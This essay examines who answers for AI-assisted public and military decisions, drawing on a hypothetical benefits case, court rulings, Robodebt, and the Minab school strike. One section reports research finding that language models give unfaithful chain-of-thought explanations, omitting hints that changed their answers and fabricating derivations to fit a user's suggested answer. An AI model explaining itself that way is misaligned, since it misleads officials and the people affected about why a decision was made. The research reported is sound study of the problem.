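Suppose Karen Holt calls the agency and asks Tom Reid why he stopped her money. He can read out the three reasons on his screen, but he doesn't know how the classifier arrived at 0.81 or whether those reasons had much to do with it. People who say that AI advice has outrun human explanation have cases like this in mind, but their complaint covers several problems. The supplier may be keeping the method secret, the method may be too complex for anyone to follow, or the explanation may read well without describing what produced the score.

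In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) adds the more ordinary problem that many people can't read computer code. An agency can solve this by hiring someone who can.

### Secrecy and complexity

A company may know how its software reaches a recommendation but keep the method a trade secret. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score. The company that sold COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the factors, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose workings were secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court answered that he had seen the score and could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but complained that the lawyers on both sides could give few answers when the court asked how COMPAS worked.

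Both of Holt's October paydays were real, and her employer had reported them correctly, so checking the inputs would not have helped her. The mistake was adding up her pay by calendar month, which she could discover only by learning how the system used her records. A court could order the supplier to disclose the method, in confidence if necessary.

Disclosure helps less when the model is too complex to follow. A classifier may combine hundreds of facts, so that the effect of irregular pay depends on a claimant's rent, her age and how often she has telephoned. Even an engineer who had every number in the model might be unable to give a reason that Holt could dispute. But the engineer could find one by experiment, without understanding the whole model. If moving the second payday from 30 October to 1 November and changing nothing else lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.34, the date of that payday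 would be a reason for the high score.

This method can fail when either of two facts would be enough to produce a high score. Suppose irregular pay alone would put Holt above the 0.70 threshold, and so would a recent change of address. Correcting either one leaves her score high, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. The engineer would have to change both together, and a model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs to try. Complexity therefore makes explanations harder to produce and sometimes incomplete, but seldom impossible.

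### Are a language model's reasons the real ones?

An official can ask a language model for its reasons, and many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that these steps are not enough to explain an answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered in producing the answer and correctly describes how they combined. A faithful explanation doesn't have to list every calculation, but it can't leave out anything decisive.

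Researchers can test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In results that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for models trained to reason at under 20 per cent, but says they are still more faithful than other models. Both named models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

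*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined the computations inside its Claude 3.5 Haiku model and found cases where the model produced a plausible derivation to support an answer the user had supplied. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the user suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The model worked backwards to 0.8, the intermediate value that would lead to 4, and presented 0.8 as though it had calculated it.

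The hint tests may exaggerate the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that a model with limited room to write may leave out an influence without misdescribing anything it includes. That distinction matters to a researcher checking whether the written steps are false, but it matters less to Holt, who needs the fact that decided her case. An explanation that omits that fact won't help her appeal, even if everything in it is true.

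A model's written reasoning is more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to reach an answer, but that models can keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. This is awkward for public administration because much of what officials ask for is easy for a language model. A model may not need written steps to judge whether a file looks suspicious, so the reasons it gives could easily have played no part in its answer. This is an inference from results on puzzles and exam questions, and researchers would have to plant influences in real case files to confirm it.

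Some specialists also treat the written steps as a true account of how a model worked. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 did this, including 14 of the 35 on medicine. They would keep using the steps to communicate with models and monitor them, but want researchers to verify the steps before calling them explanations.

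Lumbroso distinguishes language that gets people to act from language that helps them understand, and warns that text in the form of an explanation may serve only to win approval. He suggests a test that an agency could use to find out which kind it has. The agency would give the explanation to a second reader, change a fact in the case, and see whether the reader can predict what the system does next. The explanation on Reid's screen, a sharp rise in income, would fail this test because it wouldn't tell the second reader that moving one payday lowers the score.

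### Officials rationalise too

Supporters of AI advice reply that officials don't know their own reasons either. Caputo made this point about government decisions, and it has experimental support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

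Language models have made almost the same mistake. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the position. So a rule that a decision is legitimate only if the stated reasons are complete would disqualify many human decisions as well.

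A model is easier to investigate than an official in one respect. If the agency has kept the version it used, an engineer can give the model the same file a thousand times and change one fact each time. Reid can't decide Holt's claim again without remembering the first time. But an official can be easier to investigate in other ways, because he leaves emails, has colleagues who saw what he did, and can be questioned under oath.

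Both points mattered when the American government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The federal court ruling *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) helped to choose the grants. One of the two staff members gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the endowment's own staff had not flagged. He asked it "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and limited the answer to 120 characters. He didn't define the term and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

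The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, signed the cancellation letters without knowing that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. He had asked the two DOGE staff members to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI, but they refused. When lawyers later questioned him, he agreed that several of the reasons made no sense, and he couldn't say why some grants were cancelled and others weren't. McMahon concluded that an official who can't explain such differences does not exercise "meaningful decisionmaking authority", and called his signature a "fig leaf". She ruled that the staff members had made the decisions without legal authority, and that the cancellations also violated the Constitution.

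McMahon treated McDonald's inability to explain the decisions as evidence that he hadn't made them. This test works well when the machine's reasons are clumsy, but it will be less reliable as they improve. If ChatGPT had written a persuasive page on each grant, McDonald could have read the pages the night before and explained every cancellation without having had any more control over them. In that case, his emails would have been better evidence of who made the decisions than his explanations.

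AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers this possibility because generative AI can supply both a recommendation and the reasons for it, which an overworked official can then sign. The article cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who thinks rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it produces decent decisions without too much time or expense. It also raises the question of whether thinking is a duty that officials may not delegate. Samaha's position is easy to accept for a routine grant renewal, but harder when the signature is supposed to assure Holt that somebody considered her case.

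### What an official must find out

British law requires public bodies to give reasons for some decisions but not all. Sales explains that a statute may require reasons, and that courts also insist on them where fairness demands it. In one case the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that a minister who fixes a prisoner's minimum term must show "how his mind is working". Courts are suspicious of reasons given only after someone challenges a decision. Sales would be a little more patient with automated systems, which may not produce reasons immediately, but he wants courts to examine late explanations carefully when the responsible official can't say why the system reached its result.

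American law has a comparable requirement. Courts must set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by federal agencies, so an agency has to reason its way to a result. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that legal scholars have always assumed a human does the reasoning.

A different British duty may be more useful to Holt, because it concerns what an official knew before deciding. It comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976, reported 1977). A Labour council in Greater Manchester had planned to abolish its five grammar schools, which chose pupils by ability. The Conservatives won the council in May 1976 and decided to keep the schools. They had until September to fill 240 places using school reports, records and interviews, and teachers' unions threatened not to cooperate.

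The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the old plan, which he could do only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said a court should ask whether the minister put "the right question" to himself and took "reasonable steps" to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had worried about whether the selection of pupils would be satisfactory, but he should have asked whether its likely faults made it unreasonable for an elected council to go ahead. Nothing showed that he had considered whether the teachers would still refuse to help if he let the council go ahead.

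Both parts of the test apply to Reid's situation. The right question was whether Holt still qualified for her benefit, and a score above 0.70 doesn't show whether she did. The relevant information included her payslips. Huq extends the duty to cover the system itself, so on that view Holt's agency would also have to know, for example, whether anyone had tested the classifier on people paid every four weeks. Reid would not have to audit the software personally, because the legal duty belongs to the agency.

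The duty is currently not very demanding. Huq explains that the authority mainly decides for itself how far to inquire, and a court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. He reports that Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts this is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig suggests closer review when a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to know whether the system works.

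Suppose the agency tested its classifier on 10,000 old claims and found it 95 per cent accurate, but never broke the results down by how often people were paid. Under the ordinary test, the agency could argue that a reasonable authority might have stopped there. Under Craig's approach, a judge could press the agency to explain why it hadn't looked further before stopping money that people need for food and rent. Huq might reach the same result by stressing that Reid accepted nearly every recommendation. But the agency would probably reply that its officers exercised their own judgement. Huq's argument would then depend on records of what they did. Craig's approach seems safer for claimants because it depends more on what is at stake for them.

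Holt would face practical obstacles under either approach. She must ask for judicial review promptly, normally within three months, but may not learn in that time that a system scored her. Sales suggests that courts should extend the deadline in suitable cases and expect agencies to disclose how a system works before a claim begins. If there are signs of a wider fault, he would make the agency explain the system's results in other cases too. He made these proposals in a lecture, and judges have had little chance to adopt or reject them. Tomlinson and Thomas, in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, say that British courts have decided so few relevant cases that public bodies may be expanding their use of systems they will later discover are unlawful.

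### A right to an explanation

European law gives some people a direct right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of CK, a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not fully explain it because of trade secrecy. The information Dun & Bradstreet did give CK was baffling. It sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight.

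The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The complexity of the process did not excuse the firm from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Holt, such an explanation could be one sentence: "If your second October payday had fallen on 1 November, we would have paid you."

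The words "actually applied" matter most for language models. An account written by a model should fail the Court's test if it doesn't describe how the model used somebody's data, however clear and sensible it is. An agency would therefore need something like the engineer's experiment to know whether it had complied.

The Court also ruled that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret. The Wisconsin judges in *Loomis*, by contrast, approved the use of a score although neither they nor the defendant knew how the company had calculated it.

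However, the right has a large gap because the ruling concerns decisions that are solely automated. The agency could argue that Reid's click means Holt's case doesn't qualify. She would then have to show that his review was nominal or, relying on the SCHUFA ruling, that the score was itself the decision. Someone whose case was carelessly reviewed by a human might therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than someone whose case had no human review.

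### Who takes the blame

Even a perfect explanation of Holt's suspension would not settle who should answer for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can answer for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that its makers could not have predicted and its operators can't control. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unfair, so society must give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

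The weak point in this argument is how much people need to predict. Holt's fraud manager could not have predicted her score of 0.81, but he could have known that a threshold of 0.70 would stop some honest people's payments, and he could have asked how many. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) takes a similar position on institutions, saying that agencies should answer for their vendors' use of AI as well as their own.

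*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the court in the humanities case similarly rejected the government's attempt to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers. The court said the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

This objection removes most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose the agency tests its classifier thoroughly, publishes the results and still harms a few people through a combination of facts that no sensible test would have included. It would be hard to say anyone had behaved badly. The agency could still owe those people their money, compensation and a correction, because a duty to repair harm does not depend on finding someone at fault.

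The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when a valve received the signal to close, so the valve looked closed even though it had stuck open. Many people still blamed mainly the operators.

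Reid could easily become a moral crumple zone. If a newspaper took up Holt's case, the agency could truthfully say that its rules required Reid to review the evidence and that he had failed to open the payslips. He does deserve some criticism, but the people who designed his screen and his working day had more control over how often he would leave evidence unopened.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

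Two large welfare scandals show who has answered for automated decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated rule, not modern AI. From 2015, it took tax office records of annual income for people who had received benefits, divided each person's income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her $13,000 over the year gives $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, the system calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight and a debt of $2,275. She owes nothing, but has to find old payslips to prove it. Staff used to do more of that checking themselves. The government pursued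 more than 400,000 people for debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing document. This harsh reading of the law caused much of the damage and had nothing to do with software. But from 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high.

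| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Early official warning | Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law | The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in August 2017 |
| End of the central practice | November 2019 | October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule |
| Money | A settlement worth A$1.8 billion in 2021, mostly refunds and cancelled debts; another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | €30,000 for each recognised victim, announced in December 2020 |
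| Institutions | A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 | The cabinet resigned in January 2021; the privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December |
| Individuals | An inquiry in 2024 found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code | Prosecutors declined in 2021 to open a criminal case against the tax authority |

Neither scandal left a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Robodebt used simple arithmetic with predictable results, and people chose to run it. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had failed to make an obvious inquiry about whether it was lawful, which is close to the fault the judges identified in *Tameside*. Morrison rejected the finding. In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned only two months before an election, and the same prime minister led the next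 government.

Answers came late even though the Australian rule was easy to understand. Averaging ended nearly five years after the lawyers' warning, and the inquiry's findings about individual officials came almost five years after that. One reason was that the department didn't appeal when tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases from 2017, and it kept using the method for everyone else. An appeal might have led to a binding judgment. Holt's appeal could end the same way, with her payment restored and the income window unchanged.

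A learning system would probably have made the delay longer. A Robodebt victim with her payslips could show where the calculation went wrong, while a parent whom the Dutch model selected could not reproduce her score. Legislators could shorten the delay without waiting for better explanations. They could require an agency that loses ten appeals on the same point to stop using the method until a higher court rules on it. This rule would not have undone the first Robodebt debts, but it might have brought averaging before a judge years earlier.

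## Who decides when AI recommends military targets?

A missile strike can't be reversed the way an agency can restore Karen Holt's payment after a successful appeal, so an officer who approves a recommended target has to find any mistake beforehand. The best-documented recent case is the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the company Palantir. On the first day, an American strike destroyed a primary school in Minab.

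### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. It now does much more, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes. A strike planned with Maven goes roughly like this:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
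2. It proposes targets. A commander can ask for a particular kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders.
3. It ranks the proposed targets by strategic importance.
4. It finds the unit in the best position to strike and suggests a plan, including the direction of attack and the weapon.
5. Officers review the target, and a commander approves the strike. Choosing the plan takes a few clicks.
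6. After the strike, Maven goes through the damage reports.
7. It produces a new list, and the cycle starts again within minutes.

Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for the work Maven now does, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Within Maven, language models scan and summarise documents. Anthropic's Claude had this role from late 2024 until the Pentagon barred the company over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government legal brief later showed that the military was using Elon Musk's Grok in Maven against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

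The commander has all the formal authority and exercises it at the fifth step. By then, the first four steps have determined which sites she sees, in what order, and how they are described. She may never look at a site that Maven ranks 900th. If the record describes a building as a naval facility, nothing on her screen prompts her to ask whether it is a school. The software and whoever wrote the description, perhaps years earlier, each control part of her agenda.

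Maven itself can also misidentify objects. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, it recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better. These figures matter more for targets such as vehicles, which somebody has to find and recognise on the day, than for a building that analysts labelled long ago.

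### The work of reviewing 13,000 targets

By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. If one officer spent an hour reviewing each target, the reviews would take about 43 officers on eight-hour shifts every day. On the first day, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets.

| Review time per target | Officers needed on an average day | Officers needed on the first day |
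|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 5 | 15 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 42 |
| 1 hour | 43 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 171 | 500 |

Five officers working at Tom Reid's pace of seven minutes a file could have approved every target US forces struck on an average day of the war.

These figures only illustrate the load. Analysts had vetted many of the targets before the war, so officers had less to check. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, which a count of strikes leaves out. If they rejected one in five, spending an hour on each target would take about 53 officers a day instead of 43. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no number.

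In 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, and sources said the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. At that pace, an officer could approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift, and about 144 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military denied using a system that identifies militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

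### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite images in which separate entrances appear between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. On the morning of the strike, a Saturday and a school day, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. Many of the children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

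Early reports counted at least 165 dead (Michigan Public (2026)) and at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)), while Iranian state media settled on 168. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor's figure in November was 156, including 120 children. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it is based on named individuals, although its researchers had no access to the site.

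The first American accounts, in March, blamed people. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Officials told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti reported much the same from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades for US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. Analysts had failed to notice the new walls and entrance, or to record public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

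If this account is right, people decided to strike the school, but the important decision came well before the war. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. At Minab they would have seen a record of a military compound and had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new images. The approving commander depended on that record much as Reid depended on his score. Even without AI, an official can end up with authority in name only if her file is wrong and she has no other source.

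By July, a US official had told the Associated Press that an analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the finding had not spread across intelligence and military staffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, the analyst recorded this in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

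So the analyst knew about the school but could not take it off a target list. That power belonged to the commander, who did not know about the school. An extra hour would have helped the commander's staff only if they had spent it looking outside the database. The Allegheny call screeners, who caught many of their tool's errors, could consult the original records. Targeting staff have a similar step, target vetting, in which they check the intelligence behind a target. But it is optional, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone did it for Minab.

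The New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the school had had its own entrances for at least three years and a play area for about two, so somebody looking closely at the images might well have seen a school, or at least a reason to ask. The age of the images therefore does not fully explain the mistake. A better explanation, though an inference, is that each reviewer checked whether the target was still there and none reconsidered what it was. The unpublished inquiry could confirm or refute this.

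In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing people involved in it. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarises the investigation, reports that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. It also reports that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, that work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts, and that no specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter that draws on the same investigation, adds that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that some staff had expected Maven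 to flag out-of-date intelligence.

Headlines such as International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) go further than the reported findings, which list staff cuts and old intelligence alongside reliance on AI. The March and September accounts also conflict less than they seem to. People mislabelled the site and did not correct the label, Maven recommended the mislabelled site as a target, and people approved the recommendation.

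It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. Several human reviews had already missed the change, and the compound was probably on a target list anyway. Even the specialists might have missed it. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, said staff knew the list of protected sites such as schools was out of date. But slower work would have given more people a chance to look, and one of them might have searched for the place online.

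Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. By this account, authority stays entirely with the military, which owns the data and makes the decision. That may accurately describe the contract, and software can repeat a wrong label while working as designed. But a site on a ranked list of recommended targets looks more thoroughly checked than the same site in an old database. If staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence while Palantir considered that the military's job, neither made the check because each was relying on the other.

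David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Bloomberg likewise described software that informed a human process and did not order the attack. Both those who blame AI and those who do not therefore accept that a human was in the loop. They disagree about how much that person knew and had time to find out.

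Nobody has publicly answered for the strike. Lawmakers say that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent). Members of Congress demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said around the same time that he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November. By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul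 in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### The military case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This argument is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in place for 30 minutes. If planners need 25 minutes to identify it and choose a weapon, the reviewer has five minutes left. If Maven cuts the planning to five minutes, she has 25. Fast software can therefore give people more time to think, and a launcher that escapes may fire missiles that kill civilians.

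A commander can also use the saved time to strike more launchers, and the reports from Iran suggest that this is mostly what happened. Erfan describes an order for an extensive opening assault that left staff far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. The reviewer gets her 25 minutes only if somebody decides to set them aside for her.

Speed matters much less when the target is a building. The Minab compound had been in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it at any time in the previous decade. Commanders have a reason to hit many fixed sites at once on the first day, before the enemy moves people and equipment out, but analysts could still have checked those sites slowly and in advance. Albergotti notes that the military's AI is mostly meant to identify unknown or moving targets, and that fixed ones come from lists prepared beforehand. An army could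 reasonably set different minimum review times for these two kinds of target.

Critics also doubt that faster targeting wins wars. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in November. These continued attacks weaken the claim that speed was worth the extra risk to civilians. They don't show that Maven performed badly, because a system can choose targets well even in an unwise war.

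People have made targeting mistakes in a hurry without AI. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what soldiers already do. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, and he points out that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features to protect civilians.

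In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. The rise alone does not establish that AI caused it, since commanders may have changed the number or type of strikes in the same period. But supporters who say that AI makes war more precise would have expected civilian harm to fall, and they have to explain why it did not.

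### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, treats autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. In 2021 it called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they operate.

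The ICRC is less strict about systems that only recommend. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it accepted that such tools could help commanders protect civilians by gathering more information faster. But it warned that overreliance on their output could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. It wants people to keep control of decisions that endanger life and to make the legal judgements themselves, since the laws of war place obligations on people, not machines.

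One of those obligations, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, bears directly on Minab. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Like the duty in *Tameside*, the duty to verify concerns the steps a decision-maker takes to learn the facts. AI may make it more demanding. Nobody could search every map and business listing for 1,000 sites by hand in one night, but if software can do it in minutes, a commander will find it harder to say that the search was not feasible.

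### Why rules for autonomous weapons miss recommendations

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before the military develops or fields them.

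A drone that picks out a truck and destroys it without consulting anyone is an autonomous weapon, and senior officials will probably have had to approve the weapon. If Maven picks out the same truck, an officer may click to approve the strike after ten seconds, and an ordinary missile then flies to the coordinates. Maven is not a weapon and the missile did not select its target, so neither needs the senior review. The officer's click makes the legal difference between the two strikes, even if the officer would have approved anything on the screen. A reviewer's click can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR in the same way.

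Members of Congress tried to close this gap in the defence bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including those that develop targets or choose weapons. The guidelines would cover Maven regardless of how many people approved its recommendations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who calls this a "big change". Clark wants governance because in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another as they work. When software does their work, those checks disappear even if a person still gives final approval. Bill Bender, a retired general, also supports oversight but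 worries that officials will be slow to loosen the restrictions as AI improves.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill on 10 June. Senator Mark Kelly promoted part of it as a guarantee of "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). To support human judgement, the committee's text would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The text would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The committee also urged the Pentagon to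 "maximize uses" of these technologies, while the office that would test them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The requirement to be able to intervene would have changed nothing at Minab, because the commander could already refuse any target. The records would have been more useful, because an officer who had to see the date and source of each piece of evidence might have asked why a target was based on pictures from 2019. A repository of near misses could also have helped, if an earlier reviewer had caught a similar mistake elsewhere and the military had looked for others like it. The House text would have brought Maven under a policy, but the Pentagon would have written that policy and might have required only another signature. Neither proposal becomes binding unless both chambers pass an act that includes it.

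International promises are even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's report on the talks noted that no written statement contained that agreement. Even a signed treaty with Bessent's wording would have permitted the Minab strike, because humans were involved from the first label to the final approval. A more useful promise would specify what the human must have seen, such as a recent image and the results of a search for civilian use.

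### Asking AI to check the targets

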